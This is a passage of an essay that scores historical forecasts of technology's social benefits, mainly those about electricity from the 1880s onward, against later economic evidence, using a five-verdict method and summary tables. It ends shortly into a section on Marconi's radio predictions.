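# How accurate past forecasts of technology's social benefits were, and what that implies for claims about AGI

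## What a forecast of social benefit is and how to score one

From the 1880s onward, inventors, company directors, officials and scholars predicted that electricity, radio, television, the internet and social media would lighten work, educate children, bring nations closer together or improve government. People now make similar predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Nobody can check the AGI predictions yet, but enough time has passed to compare many of the older ones with what happened. That comparison gives some idea of how far to trust the new ones.

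A benefit forecast is a public, datable statement that a technology will improve people's lives in a specified way. General optimism does not count, because it has no author, no date and no claim to check.

### Why these five technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out these three traits in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer in mind.

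Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, put the light bulb and the dynamo in different classes of technology, though both are electrical. Better light raised productivity (output per hour worked) as workplaces installed bulbs, but the direct gain stopped growing once the market was full. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, first let factories replace their belts and shafts with wires and motors. Owners then found they could rearrange the whole factory, which raised productivity again. Much of the benefit of a technology like the dynamo therefore depends on things nobody has invented at the time of the forecast. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, think it clearly impossible to predict the full course of a general-purpose technology, even after people have recognised it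 as one.

The list of general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues adapt from earlier work includes electricity and the internet but not radio, television or social media. Bekar and colleagues mention radio and television sets as products that electricity made possible, and social media as an outgrowth of modern computing and communications. They also set a stricter test than most for general-purpose technologies, with six traits, including a lack of close substitutes.

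Economists disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the historian Joel Mokyr (2006) complained that an earlier list by the same three economists left out the screw, which goes into almost every machine, but included ships and printing presses, which have only one final output, though people put it to many uses. If the printing press belongs, it is hard to see why broadcasting, which also reproduces information for almost any purpose, does not. Moser and Nicholas argued in 2004, from patent citations, that even electricity did not qualify. Bekar and colleagues answer that inventors of radios and computers did not typically mention electricity in their patents, however much they depended on it. In *The Internet as a General-Purpose Technology*, Clarke compared firms around the world and found that internet access was associated with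 faster growth and higher productivity, but found no robust link for fixed-line or mobile telephony.

For judging forecasts, the five technologies' similarities matter more than their label. All five reached a very large public and drew written promises about their effects on society. Gordon's *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions* offers a precedent for a looser grouping, since it places radio beside electricity among the great inventions of the late nineteenth century.

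They also cover two sides of AI that no single one of them covers, since firms use AI as an input, like electric power, and individuals use it much as they use a medium. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew poll in which 64 per cent of American teenagers had used a chatbot, more than half of them to look for information and get help with schoolwork. Whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is general-purpose is still partly a matter of judgement. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, an OECD working paper, concludes that it appears to have the three traits. Baily and colleagues called the evidence "substantial" in 2025 and "suggestive" in 2026. These technologies are a loose fit as a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, though such a class need not match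 the new case in every respect.

### Technology, adoption and effect forecasts

People who predict a device's future tend to mix three kinds of forecast. A technology forecast is about what a device will do or when it will exist. In 1993, for example, Arthur C. Clarke looked at an early electronic book from Sony and told *Wired* magazine that later versions would be smaller and lighter. An adoption forecast is about how many people will use a technology, and when. An effect forecast is about what will change in society because people use it.

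A benefit forecast is a kind of effect forecast, but many effect forecasts promise no benefit. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions from newspapers, magazines and one book of the early 1990s, and sorted them with a typology that Ithiel de Sola Pool had devised for the telephone. One contributor to *Wired* expected the internet to make geography matter less in human relations, but didn't say whether that would be good. An engineer expected violent conflict between virtual and actual communities by 2015. *Time*'s board of economists did promise a benefit, writing that the internet would "transform nearly everything, mostly for good", but gave readers no way to check it.

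Two guesses about the size of the internet show how little we can learn about social benefit from an adoption forecast. In December 1994 *Wired* quoted Vinton Cerf, an engineer whom many call the father of the internet, as expecting 300 million users by the end of the decade. Nicholas Negroponte, a professor at MIT, guessed that one billion people would be connected by 2000, though Book and Frontani don't say when he made the guess.

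Both forecasts can be checked against a US Commerce Department report. *Digital Economy 2000* (Buckley, Montes and colleagues, 2000) put the number of people with internet access at 304 million in March 2000. (The estimate came from a private firm, Nua Internet Surveys, and the department stated that it did not validate such numbers.) By that estimate, Cerf was almost exactly right and Negroponte was more than three times too high. Cerf's accuracy is impressive because the same report gives three million users for 1994, so he had forecast a hundredfold rise in about five years.

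Even here, the result depends a little on the date of the count. Nua's figure for March 1999 was 171 million. If the number rose by the same amount each month over the following year, about 270 million people were online at the end of 1999, and Cerf's forecast was about 11 per cent too high.

None of this shows whether any of those people were better off. People may go online because it helps them, because an employer requires it, or because everyone they know is already there. Cerf's number would have been just as accurate if the internet had made all 300 million people worse off. Buckley and colleagues believed that the "digital revolution" was improving many lives, and they described people shopping, looking for work and reading about their illnesses online. But the evidence for the improvement was anecdotal in 2000, as they acknowledged.

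### The scoring procedure

Scoring starts by splitting a statement into single claims. In December 1992 Cerf made three claims to the *Boston Globe*: there would be 100 million American users by the end of the decade, there would be tens of millions more abroad, and contact on this scale "has got to change the way we think about our world". Nua's count for March 2000 had 137 million people online in the United States and Canada together and roughly 167 million in the rest of the world. The American figure was therefore about right or somewhat low, and "tens of millions" was too low. The third claim is an effect forecast, but nobody can score it because it gives no direction or measure. A scorer who treated the statement as a single claim would have counted it all as a success, including the part that can't be tested.

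For each claim, the scorer then records the date, the author, any stake the author has in the technology, and any condition attached to the claim. The date determines what the author could have known and when the promised benefit is due. Many forecasters have a stake in the technology, including most of those whose predictions about the internet Book and Frontani collected. A stake does not make a forecast wrong or affect the verdict, but recording it helps the scorer see later which kinds of forecaster erred and in which direction.

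The next step is to choose a measure of the outcome, preferably before looking at the results. The measure should follow the wording of the promise. If someone promised less housework, it should be hours of housework, not sales of washing machines. Choosing a measure can be hard, since even estimates of adoption vary widely between surveys. Baily and colleagues report that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026 according to the Census Bureau, while McKinsey had found 88 per cent in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, nearly all of it small firms, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly large corporations.

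Economic measures also have gaps. In 2000 the official figures showed productivity falling in several service industries that had invested heavily in computers, including health care, and Buckley and colleagues suspected the statistics were wrong. Productivity also leaves out much of what people gain from free services. Economists try to measure this gain as consumer surplus, the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it.

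The hardest question is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the technology. School enrolment, incomes and life expectancy rose through much of the twentieth century for many reasons, so a forecaster who promised any of them from a new device will look right whether or not the device contributed. Bekar and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which electricity is taken away and everyone turns to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the high-speed computer. Other inventions look less important under the same test. Without television, people would still have had radio, cinema and newspapers, so the effect of television is only the difference between a world with all four and a world with three.

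The claim then receives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Delivered | The benefit came at about the stated size and time, and good evidence credits the technology with it |
| Delivered late or in part | The benefit came well after the stated time, or was much smaller, or reached only some of the people the forecaster named |
| Not delivered | The benefit did not come, or it came for other reasons |
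| Condition not met | The forecast depended on a policy or other step that nobody took |
| Cannot be scored | The claim is too vague to test, or no adequate evidence exists |

We judge a forecast by the claim its author made. If a technology delivers the promised benefit but does serious harm elsewhere, the verdict is still "delivered". We estimate net benefit, the gains minus the harms, only when the claim was about the overall balance.

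A forecast is scored "condition not met" when it depended on a condition that was never fulfilled. Suppose a minister says that a new network will raise school results if the state connects every classroom free of charge, and the state never does. Neither flat nor better results would show whether the minister was right. This verdict is easy to abuse because almost any failed promise looks conditional in hindsight. It therefore applies only if the forecaster stated the condition at the time, and specifically enough for a reader to tell whether it was met.

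Real forecasts are rarely as clear as the minister's. In 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton told *Wired* that "once Al Gore gets the fiber optic highways in place" he would be able to watch any public meeting of Congress over the internet. Taken literally, the forecast depended on a government programme. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had predicted in the same magazine that private companies would build the network, and federal funding of the internet ended in 1995, yet viewers can now watch Congress online. Crichton's condition was not met if it required Gore's programme, but it was met if it required only fast cables, whoever built them. The second reading seems fairer to Crichton, but a scorer could defend either.

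### How researchers estimate an effect

Three research designs supply most of the stronger evidence on what a technology changed.

- **Randomised trial.** Researchers give a technology to some people or places by lot, or pay some people to stop using it, and compare them with the rest. Because chance decides who is in which group, other differences should roughly cancel out, though few trials last long enough to catch slow changes.
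- **Staggered rollout.** Networks rarely reach every town at once, so researchers compare the change in towns that have just gained service with the change over the same years in towns still waiting. The comparison works only if both sets of towns would otherwise have moved in parallel, and it misleads if companies served the most promising towns first.
- **Signal strength or terrain as a natural experiment.** Hills and distance weaken a broadcast signal, so two similar villages may get very different reception for reasons that have little to do with the villagers. Researchers compare the villages on the assumption that the terrain affects the outcome only through the signal.

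All three designs compare people who have more of a technology with people who have less of it at the same time, so they can miss a change that affects everyone. A trial may show that a student gains by leaving a social network while all their friends stay on it, but not what would happen if the whole school left. Claims about peace or the quality of government are often about changes that affect everyone, which is one reason so many of them are classed as "cannot be scored".

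### Limits of the method

Editors and historians pick out striking forecasts, and a spectacular failure is more quotable than a modest promise that came true. A tally of well-known forecasts will therefore probably make forecasters look worse than they were. For example, Book and Frontani report that Negroponte drew a good deal of publicity and criticism for his guess of a billion internet users, but they report no similar reaction to Cerf's far more accurate guess.

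Vague wording protects a forecaster from being proved wrong. Book and Frontani declined to grade their 244 predictions because most were worded in ways that made measurement impossible, and observed that anyone who gave a date took a risk. Scoring therefore penalizes specific forecasters more than vague ones.

In addition, a single scorer chose the forecasts and graded them, and no panel graded them independently. The boundary between "delivered late or in part" and "not delivered" often depends on how much delay the scorer accepts.

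## Electricity from the 1880s and the promise of less toil and a rural revival

In October 1878 Thomas Edison announced an electric lamp soft enough for ordinary homes, and gas shares fell sharply. He could not yet make the lamp reliable. Two years later he published an article called "The success of the electric light", in which he admitted that he had failed to deliver the light (Gooday, 2005, *Electrical futures past*). Customers could buy electric light from 1882, but only in the financial districts of New York and central London, and it cost far more than gas.

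Most American homes waited decades for electricity. At the start of the 1920s only 35 per cent of Americans had it at home, according to Gizmodo. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that by 1930 about 85 per cent of homes in towns and other non-farm areas had it, against fewer than 10 per cent of farms. The share of farms with electricity reached 95 per cent only in 1955. Yet in 1912 *The Marvel House*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past, had already described a model home in New Jersey full of electrical devices "now practicable even in the most remote districts".

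Electricity's slow spread affects how forecasts about it should be scored, because a promise made in 1890 about the electric home could not have come true for most Americans for more than thirty years, or for most farm families for more than fifty.

### Manual labour and the factory

In February 1892 the inventor Nikola Tesla showed lamps that glowed without wires to an audience at the Royal Institution in London. The next month James Gordon, a British electrical engineer, wrote that "most manual labour will become unnecessary" because everyone would have unlimited power at hand. He said this would follow if Tesla's results ever fulfilled the "bold dreams of scientific imagination". Without that condition, the forecast looks like a plain failure. Tesla Universe reprints the full article as *The Latest Electrical Discovery*.

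Gordon hoped to draw power from the ether, a thin fluid that many physicists of the time believed filled all space. He wrote that the colliding particles in an ordinary room held many millions of horsepower. In his account, the collisions cancelled out because they came from every direction, but machines could use the power if someone made most of the particles move the same way. Nobody has done this. Physicists later gave up the ether, and the laws of thermodynamics rule out running an engine on the random motion of molecules at a single temperature. The forecast therefore scores "condition not met", though no government or company could have met the condition. Gordon also had a stake, since Gooday describes him as a consultant seeking business for electrical projects.

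Edison made a similar promise in 1910 but attached no conditions. In an interview printed in the *Timaru Herald* and archived by Papers Past, he said that factories of the future would have no manual labour, only superintendents watching the machines. He credited automatic machinery and did not mention electricity by name. He also expected that within 200 years, or by 2110, an ordinary labourer would live as well as someone on £40,000 a year did in 1910.

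For the first few decades, electricity had almost the opposite effect on factory work. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, studied men's jobs in American counties between 1910 and 1940. Power companies built first where there was already industry, so they used each county's hydroelectric potential, which depends on its rivers and terrain, to isolate grid growth unrelated to local demand. They estimate that electrification raised the share of men working as operatives, or semi-skilled machine workers, by 3.5 percentage points in the average county, more than half of the national increase.

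Many of these men would otherwise have been farmers, whose share fell by 2.9 points because of electrification. In the factories, operatives took over work that had once needed craftsmen who could make an item from start to finish. Electricity changed manual labour a good deal and created more of one kind, operative work. Edison's forecast scores "not delivered", though he never said when the factories of the future would arrive.

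Factories became far more productive, but only about forty years after the first public power stations opened. The historian Warren Devine explained much of the delay in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop every machine in the building. The first owners to buy electric motors often put a big one where the engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

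The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also put up lighter buildings, because the ceiling no longer carried heavy shafts, and run one department while another stood idle. These changes required a new factory or an expensive conversion. By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, more than half by about 1920 and nearly four-fifths by 1929.

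The economist Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the delay made economic sense, and compared it to the slow returns from computers. Owners had little reason to scrap steam plants that still worked, so the new layouts spread mainly as industries expanded and built new factories. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design these layouts. Productivity then surged in the 1920s. Gaggl and colleagues cite an estimate by David and Gavin Wright that electricity contributed half of a fivefold increase in the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) during that decade.

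Lenin's forecast was also about production. In 1920 he set up a commission to plan the electrification of Russia and declared that communism was "the Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country". He said industry could not progress without electricity. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* calls Lenin's forecast the most memorable of the many prophecies that accompanied the era's electrification plans.

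The American evidence supports the general idea that electricity transforms production. Lenin, however, said that electricity was necessary, which is harder to test because we cannot observe a Soviet Union that tried to industrialise without it. The Soviet Union also collectivised farms and forced resources into heavy industry while it built power stations, so the claim falls under "cannot be scored".

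### Housework

Edison told *Good Housekeeping* in October 1912 that the housewife of the future would be "neither a slave to servants nor herself a drudge". The Thomas A. Edison Papers quote the interview in *Edison's Speculations on the Future*. He expected the home to need less of her attention, with electricity as her greatest help, and much of women's energy to go into broader and more constructive fields. Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania made a milder promise in 1925, telling the state's General Assembly that electricity could bring housewives the comforts of electric light, cooking and appliances.

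Edison predicted less drudgery, less time spent on the home, and more of women's effort going into other work. Historians largely accept that drudgery fell. Even Ruth Schwartz Cowan, the best-known sceptic about household technology, thought it might have greatly reduced the drudgery of housework, though she denied that it had reduced the time housework took.

The best figures on time spent on housework and family care come from Ramey (2008), *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, which uses American studies going back to 1912. Most of these studies asked people to record what they did through the day, and Ramey adjusted the early ones to make them more representative of the country. Women of prime working age spent about six fewer hours a week on this work in 1965 than in 1900, and by 2005 they spent another 12 fewer. Men spent 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged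 over everyone, including children and the old, the time spent rose slightly.

Many economists had believed that the fall was much larger. Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' work shrank by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced part of this estimate to a mistake. Lebergott had relied on a 1917 dissertation about 60 Pennsylvania families, whose housewives reported working 56 hours a week, but he had used a table that also counted work by servants and other family members, for a total of 102 hours. Another part of the estimate rested on the assumptions of a social activist who had not done a study.

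The timing of the decline in housework also counts against Edison's forecast. Electricity, running water and appliances mostly reached American homes between 1900 and 1950, but Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, found that most of the decline after 1965 came between 1965 and 1975. For full-time housewives, changes in education and in the number and age of their children could account for all of the small decline before 1965.

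Cowan argued that households used the machines to raise their standards and to do without help. An American housewife in 1950 could maintain alone a middle-class standard of health and cleanliness that had required a staff of three or four in 1850. Mokyr added that standards rose partly because women learned in the same decades that clean houses and nutritious meals protected their families from disease, so they cleaned and cooked more.

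Ramey showed that standard economic theory can explain this result. In a simple model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between appliances and household labour, ε, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When appliances get cheaper, people shift hours from housework to paid work if ε is greater than 1, keep the same balance if it equals 1, and spend more time on housework relative to paid work if it is less than 1. A washing machine that runs by itself might free an afternoon, while a vacuum cleaner might mainly lead someone to clean the carpets every week.

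Electricity still saved time on particular tasks. Lewis and Severnini cite early surveys in which a washing machine saved about nine hours a week and pumped water spared farm women a walk of roughly a mile a day. On Edison's third claim, Gaggl and colleagues cite Vidart (2020), who attributes a third of the rise in women's labour force participation between 1880 and 1960 to electricity.

The claim about drudgery counts as "delivered" and the claim about wider work as "delivered late or in part". The claim about hours is a close call, but "delivered late or in part" seems fairer than "not delivered", because it is hard to imagine women cutting their housework by 12 hours after 1965 with washtubs and coal stoves. A strict scorer could still choose "not delivered", since the big fall came after the machines had spread and probably had other causes too.

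### Leisure and pay

Pinchot also told the Assembly that electricity could give every worker a higher standard of living, more leisure and better pay. John Maynard Keynes expected more leisure too, predicting in 1930 that rising productivity would cut the working week to about 15 hours within a century, though he was writing about economic growth in general rather than electricity.

Whether the forecast of more leisure came true depends heavily on the measure. The normal week in American manufacturing fell from about 60 hours in 1900 to about 40 in 2005, which makes Pinchot's forecast look accurate. But manufacturing employed only a fifth of workers in 1900, and its hours were longer than most. Ramey and Francis (2009) counted everyone, including farmers, government employees and people without jobs. They found that people aged 25 to 54 worked about the same number of hours for pay in 2005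 as in 1900, because women's hours had risen as men's fell.

Housework filled most of what remained. Men's paid work in this age group fell from 50 hours a week to 37, and their work at home rose by about 13. Women worked 18 hours less at home and 18 hours more for pay. People aged 25 to 54 had gained five hours of leisure a week by 1980 but lost them by 2005. Teenagers and young adults gained five or six hours, much less than the drop in their paid work, because school took up most of the difference. People over 65 gained 14 hours.

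Average leisure among people aged 14 and over rose by only four or five hours a week over a century, while productivity rose eightfold. Higher pay lets people work less and still earn enough, but it also means they give up more earnings for each hour off. In the United States, these two effects roughly cancelled out. Ramey suggests that work may also have become more pleasant, or that people may have wanted new products, especially medical care, more than time off.

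Pay did rise, partly because of electricity's effect on factories, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of a century's wage growth would have happened without it. Pinchot's forecasts are also harder to judge because he did not expect any of these gains to arrive automatically.

### Pinchot's condition

Pinchot made his promises in support of a plan called Giant Power. Very large power stations would stand beside coal mines in western Pennsylvania, and high-voltage lines would carry their output to cities in the east. Branch lines would serve small towns and farms along the way. The state would devise and closely regulate new companies to build and run the stations and main lines. *It is the finest piece of government work that I know of* (Sholdice, 2014) reports that the planners wanted lower prices, especially for small customers, and borrowed much of their technical data from Ontario's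 publicly owned utility.

Pinchot said electricity could bring a civilisation happier and freer than any before it, but only under public control. Private companies were linking up across state borders, and he feared they would form a single monopoly, an "evil spider" that no state could regulate. He argued that the people had to regulate the grid effectively or own it. In his *First Message to the General Assembly of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (1931), he repeated his warning from six years earlier: "Either we must control electric power, or its masters and owners will control us." He also complained that the state's own regulator was by then a tool of the companies.

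The state legislature blocked Giant Power, and nobody built it. When Pinchot made his forecast, he stated its condition specifically enough for readers to check. His claims about leisure, pay and the dispersal of industry therefore score "condition not met".

This verdict is generous to Pinchot. In the 1930s the federal government tightened its regulation of utilities, built public dams in the Tennessee Valley and lent money to farm electricity cooperatives. If this amounted to effective public control, leisure and pay should be scored as "delivered late or in part". But private companies still generated most of the country's electricity, and the integrated public system that Pinchot described never existed. The government did intervene on a large scale in farm supply, and Morris Llewellyn Cooke, who had directed the Giant Power survey, became head of the new Rural Electrification Administration.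 Farmers got the electric light and the power for milking, feed cutting and wood sawing that Pinchot had promised, mostly between 1935 and 1955.

### The return to the countryside

Pinchot, like many reformers in the 1920s, blamed steam for the crowded industrial city. A steam engine had to drive many machines at once to be worth its cost, so it drew workers together in large plants near coal and railways. Electric wires could carry power anywhere, so it seemed that factories would shrink and move out of the cities, and that people would follow. Joseph Hart, an editor of the social science magazine *The Survey*, hoped people would then feel "the thrill of control and freedom once again", though no one checking the forecast could measure that feeling.

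Henry Ford acted on the idea. Invention & Technology lists the small water-powered plants he had opened around Dearborn, Michigan, by 1924. Seventeen men made screws and carburettor parts at Nankin, 150 women made generator cutouts at Phoenix, and 350 men made valves at Northville. Ford let village workers off at planting and harvest so they could keep farming. He wanted to "break up cities" and make villages with homes and plants the foundation of American life. He thought a single factory should need no more than 500 or 1,000 men.

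Ford said his costs in the villages were lower than at Highland Park, his big plant near Detroit. They probably looked higher once unused property and unfinished projects were counted. The parts also still went to the giant plants for assembly. Ford also wanted to complete a government dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and build a chain of electric towns, reportedly 75 miles long. He said that if Muscle Shoals was developed "along unselfish lines", hundreds of similar projects would quickly follow. The government turned him down, so that forecast counts as "condition not met".

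The writer Lewis Mumford developed the idea most fully in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). He expected electricity, together with the car, the radio and the telephone, to turn a nation of congested cities into one of balanced regions. Highly trained technicians would supervise small automated plants in pleasant places, and some manufacturing might even move into farmhouses. Mumford, too, made his forecast conditional, in his case on society giving up the economics and politics of the steam age. That condition is too vague for anyone to judge whether it was met, so it can't be used to excuse the forecast.

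The prediction of smaller factories failed because electric power removed the limit that a single steam engine had placed on a plant's size. Its supporters might have noticed this at Highland Park. Gaggl and colleagues describe how the most efficient scale of production rose dramatically as larger plants combined electric motors with innovations such as the assembly line. With electricity, a manufacturer could build a small plant in a village or a far bigger one in Detroit, and the bigger one was usually cheaper to run.

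The forecasters were more accurate about where industry would go. In the county study, rural electrification produced most of the shift from farming to factory work, and manufacturing grew in places that had been mostly rural in 1910. But the new jobs were for operatives and replaced farm work, whereas Ford had imagined people doing both farm and factory work.

### What electricity did for rural areas after 1930

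Lewis and Severnini's study is the most detailed test of how electricity affected the American countryside. They followed 2,162 mostly rural counties through the decades when farms were getting connected. The economists used the distance from each county's centre to the nearest large power station to find differences in access that had little to do with the farms themselves. More than 600 such stations opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies built them mainly to supply cities, on sites near coal, cooling water or a suitable river, and all the rural customers nearby could have used less than a tenth of the output.

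For the short run, they estimated an equation of this form:

Y = β × (closeness to a power station) + county effect + state-and-year effect + trends tied to conditions in 1930

Y is an outcome such as land value or farm employment in a given county and year. The county effect removes permanent differences between places, and the state-and-year effect removes anything that affected a whole state at once. β is the change in the outcome when a new station opens 10 miles closer. As in other studies of staggered rollouts, the economists assume that outcomes in different counties would have moved in parallel without the new stations. They found few differences between the counties in 1930 that would cast doubt on this.

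Farmland became more valuable and the farm sector grew, but local wages and other industries barely changed. Wages should have risen along with land prices if electricity only made farms more productive, and people should have accepted lower wages to live there if it only made homes better. From the mix of these two effects, the economists calculated that the average rural family would have given up 21 per cent of its annual income to live in a home with electricity. The gains exceeded the cost of the lines even where there were fewer than three farms to a mile. Ordinary income statistics would have missed most of this benefit, because families enjoyed it at home.

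In *Flip the Switch*, Kitchens and Fishback (2015) found compatible results for the federal loans of the late 1930s. The number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years, crop output and productivity rose, and the effects on the rest of the local economy were much smaller. Borrowers repaid nearly all the loans.

To study long-run effects, Lewis and Severnini compared counties where the distance to the nearest power station fell mainly in the 1930s with similar counties where it fell mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. Both groups had electricity by 1960, but the early group's advantage kept growing. By 2000 the early counties had 16 per cent more people than the late ones. Most of the new jobs were in construction, services and trade, and most of the growth was in counties near large cities.

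Much of the rural revival took the form of suburbs. A later version of *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (2017) found that farming expanded for decades in remote counties that had received power early. But near cities, population growth came with more expensive housing and fewer farm jobs. The newcomers there were better educated, richer and more often white than other residents. Early power lines helped determine which rural places became suburbs, though roads and racial segregation also shaped the movement out of the cities.

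The national pattern was similar. Between 1950 and 1990 the share of Americans living in central cities fell from 30 to 15 per cent, which Mumford would have welcomed, but the rural share also fell, from 36 to 25 per cent. Mumford's forecast that people and industry would spread out of the cities is rated "delivered late or in part", and Ford's forecast of a nation of villages is rated "not delivered".

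The American results can be checked against evidence from poorer countries. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), by Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, reports a randomised trial in 150 rural communities in western Kenya. Households in some communities could connect to the grid free or at a discount. Nearly everyone accepted a free connection, but few paid even a reduced price, and those who connected used very little power. The researchers found no meaningful effects on income, health or education in the medium run.

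Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, accepts such findings but argues, partly from the American record, that the gains take decades. Longer studies give this view mixed support. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Nearly half of the households remained unconnected, and the connected ones used little electricity, with no increase over time. In India, Burlig and Preonas found limited economic effects three to five years after a national programme reached villages. They estimate that, after costs, full electrification made small villages worse off but earned a return of 33 per cent in large ones. But over 17 years, Indian households that acquired electricity could afford to consume significantly more, according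 to Economics and Poverty's *Long term gains from electrification*.

American farmers in the 1930s could borrow cheaply to buy appliances and wire their homes, and they had milk, eggs and crops to sell to nearby cities. Many Kenyan and Rwandan families lack these advantages. A forecast that electrification would bring the same gains everywhere would have been wrong in much of rural Africa, at least for the first decade.

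### Cheaper light and healthier infants

Some of electricity's largest benefits received little attention from forecasters, or came about in ways they did not expect. One was the fall in the price of light. In 1882 the inventor St George Lane-Fox, who held electrical patents and needed customers, told an audience in London that a public electricity supply would eventually light homes at "probably" a twelfth of the cost of gas. Gas stayed competitive for years, especially after better gas mantles arrived in the 1890s, but electric light later became far cheaper than the gaslight of 1882.

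Official statistics largely missed this, for reasons William Nordhaus explained in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Statisticians tracked the prices of candles, gas, electricity or bulbs rather than the price of the light they produced. When a new lamp gave several times as much light for the same money, a price index could easily record no change. Nordhaus measured the price of a fixed quantity of light and found that conventional methods had overstated the growth in its price since about 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. If price indexes overstate the cost of living in this way, real wages have risen more than the official figures show. That strengthens the case for Pinchot's promise of better pay, though lighting is only a small part of what households buy.

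Some forecasts of cheap power were also too optimistic. Charles Steinmetz, a leading electrical engineer, predicted in 1921 that by 2021 electricity would be so cheap that meters would not be worth installing. Households would pay a fixed charge for each plug, as they then did for each water tap. In fact, households still pay for each unit of electricity they use. In the same newspaper article, Steinmetz predicted that one electrical apparatus would keep homes at 70 degrees Fahrenheit in summer and winter and control the humidity. Most American homes now have heating and air conditioning that come close to this.

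Infant health improved too, but the gains were more domestic than those the physicist William Crookes had suggested in 1892. He had said electricity might sterilise the water supply, clear London's fogs and even control the weather, and the journalist William Stead mocked him for it. In the home, electric pumps brought running water, refrigerators kept food fresh, and electric lamps replaced smoky kerosene. Lewis and Severnini also cite evidence that rural women spent the hours they saved on chores looking after their children's health, which would help explain why their total housework hardly fell.

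But most of the power came from coal. Clay, Lewis and Severnini's *Canary in a Coal Mine* (2016) estimated that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused about 3,500 infant deaths a year by 1962. Burning more coal for power still reduced infant mortality in counties where few homes had electricity, because the benefits of access outweighed the harm from smoke, but it raised infant mortality where nearly everyone already had electricity. Mumford had expected electricity to rid cities of smoke, with coal refined at the mine before burning. Instead, power stations burned it largely untreated, and much of the improvement in city air came only after pollution laws.

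### Verdicts on the electricity forecasts

| Claim | Forecaster | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most manual labour would become unnecessary | James Gordon, 1892 | Nobody found the unlimited power he assumed | Condition not met |
| Factories would have no manual labour | Edison, 1910 | Electrification at first created more machine operatives | Not delivered |
| Russian industry could not progress without electricity | Lenin, 1920 | The Soviet Union electrified and industrialised at the same time | Cannot be scored |
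| Housework would involve less drudgery | Edison, 1912 | Machines took over much of the heavy work | Delivered |
| Housework would take less time | Edison, 1912 | Women's hours fell by 6 a week by 1965 and by 12 more by 2005 | Delivered late or in part |
| Women's energy would go into wider fields | Edison, 1912 | Electricity explains perhaps a third of the rise in women's participation in paid work to 1960 | Delivered late or in part |
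| Workers would have more leisure | Pinchot, 1925 | Four or five hours more a week over a century | Condition not met |
| Workers would have better pay | Pinchot, 1925 | Pay rose greatly, partly because of electricity | Condition not met |
| Industry would disperse and slum cities decline | Pinchot, 1925 | The legislature blocked Giant Power | Condition not met |
| Farms would gain electric light and power | Pinchot, 1925 | Fewer than 10 per cent had electricity in 1930 and 95 per cent in 1955 | Delivered late or in part |
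| Villages with small plants would replace cities | Ford, early 1920s | Factories grew larger | Not delivered |
| Muscle Shoals would set off hundreds of similar projects | Ford, early 1920s | The government rejected his offer | Condition not met |
| People and industry would spread into balanced regions | Mumford, 1934 | Some factory work reached rural counties, and suburbs grew | Delivered late or in part |
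| Smoke-filled cities would disappear | Mumford, 1934 | Coal-fired power stations polluted heavily until laws restrained them | Delivered late or in part |
| Electric light would cost a twelfth as much as gas | Lane-Fox, 1882 | The price fell further than that, but only after years of competition from gas | Delivered late or in part |
| Electricity would be too cheap to meter | Steinmetz, 1921 | Households still pay by the unit | Not delivered |
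| Homes would stay at an even temperature all year | Steinmetz, 1921 | Heating and air conditioning became standard in the United States | Delivered |

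## Radio from 1912 and the promise of peace, education and better politics

In October 1912 *Technical World Magazine* published *Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912), an interview with Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor whose company sold wireless telegraphs to governments and shipping lines. In long quotations, Marconi predicted that the "wireless era" would make war impossible "because it will make war ridiculous". He also expected wireless power for every home and factory within two generations, and an end to the great private corporations. Ivan Narodny was a revolutionary exile from the Russian Empire and may have coloured the political views he attributed to Marconi. Some of the engineering also sounds borrowed, since the interview mentions a "magnifying transmitter", which was Tesla's name for one of his own machines.

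### Marconi's claims

The claim about war is the easiest to score, and the verdict is "not delivered". The First World War began less than two years later, and its armies and navies used wireless from the start. Marconi never explained why wireless should make war ridiculous, and in the same interview he listed "military purposes" among the possible uses of his waves. The wireless era arguably never came, because wireless power never did, but Marconi said it "surely" would come, so its arrival was part of the forecast and not a condition.

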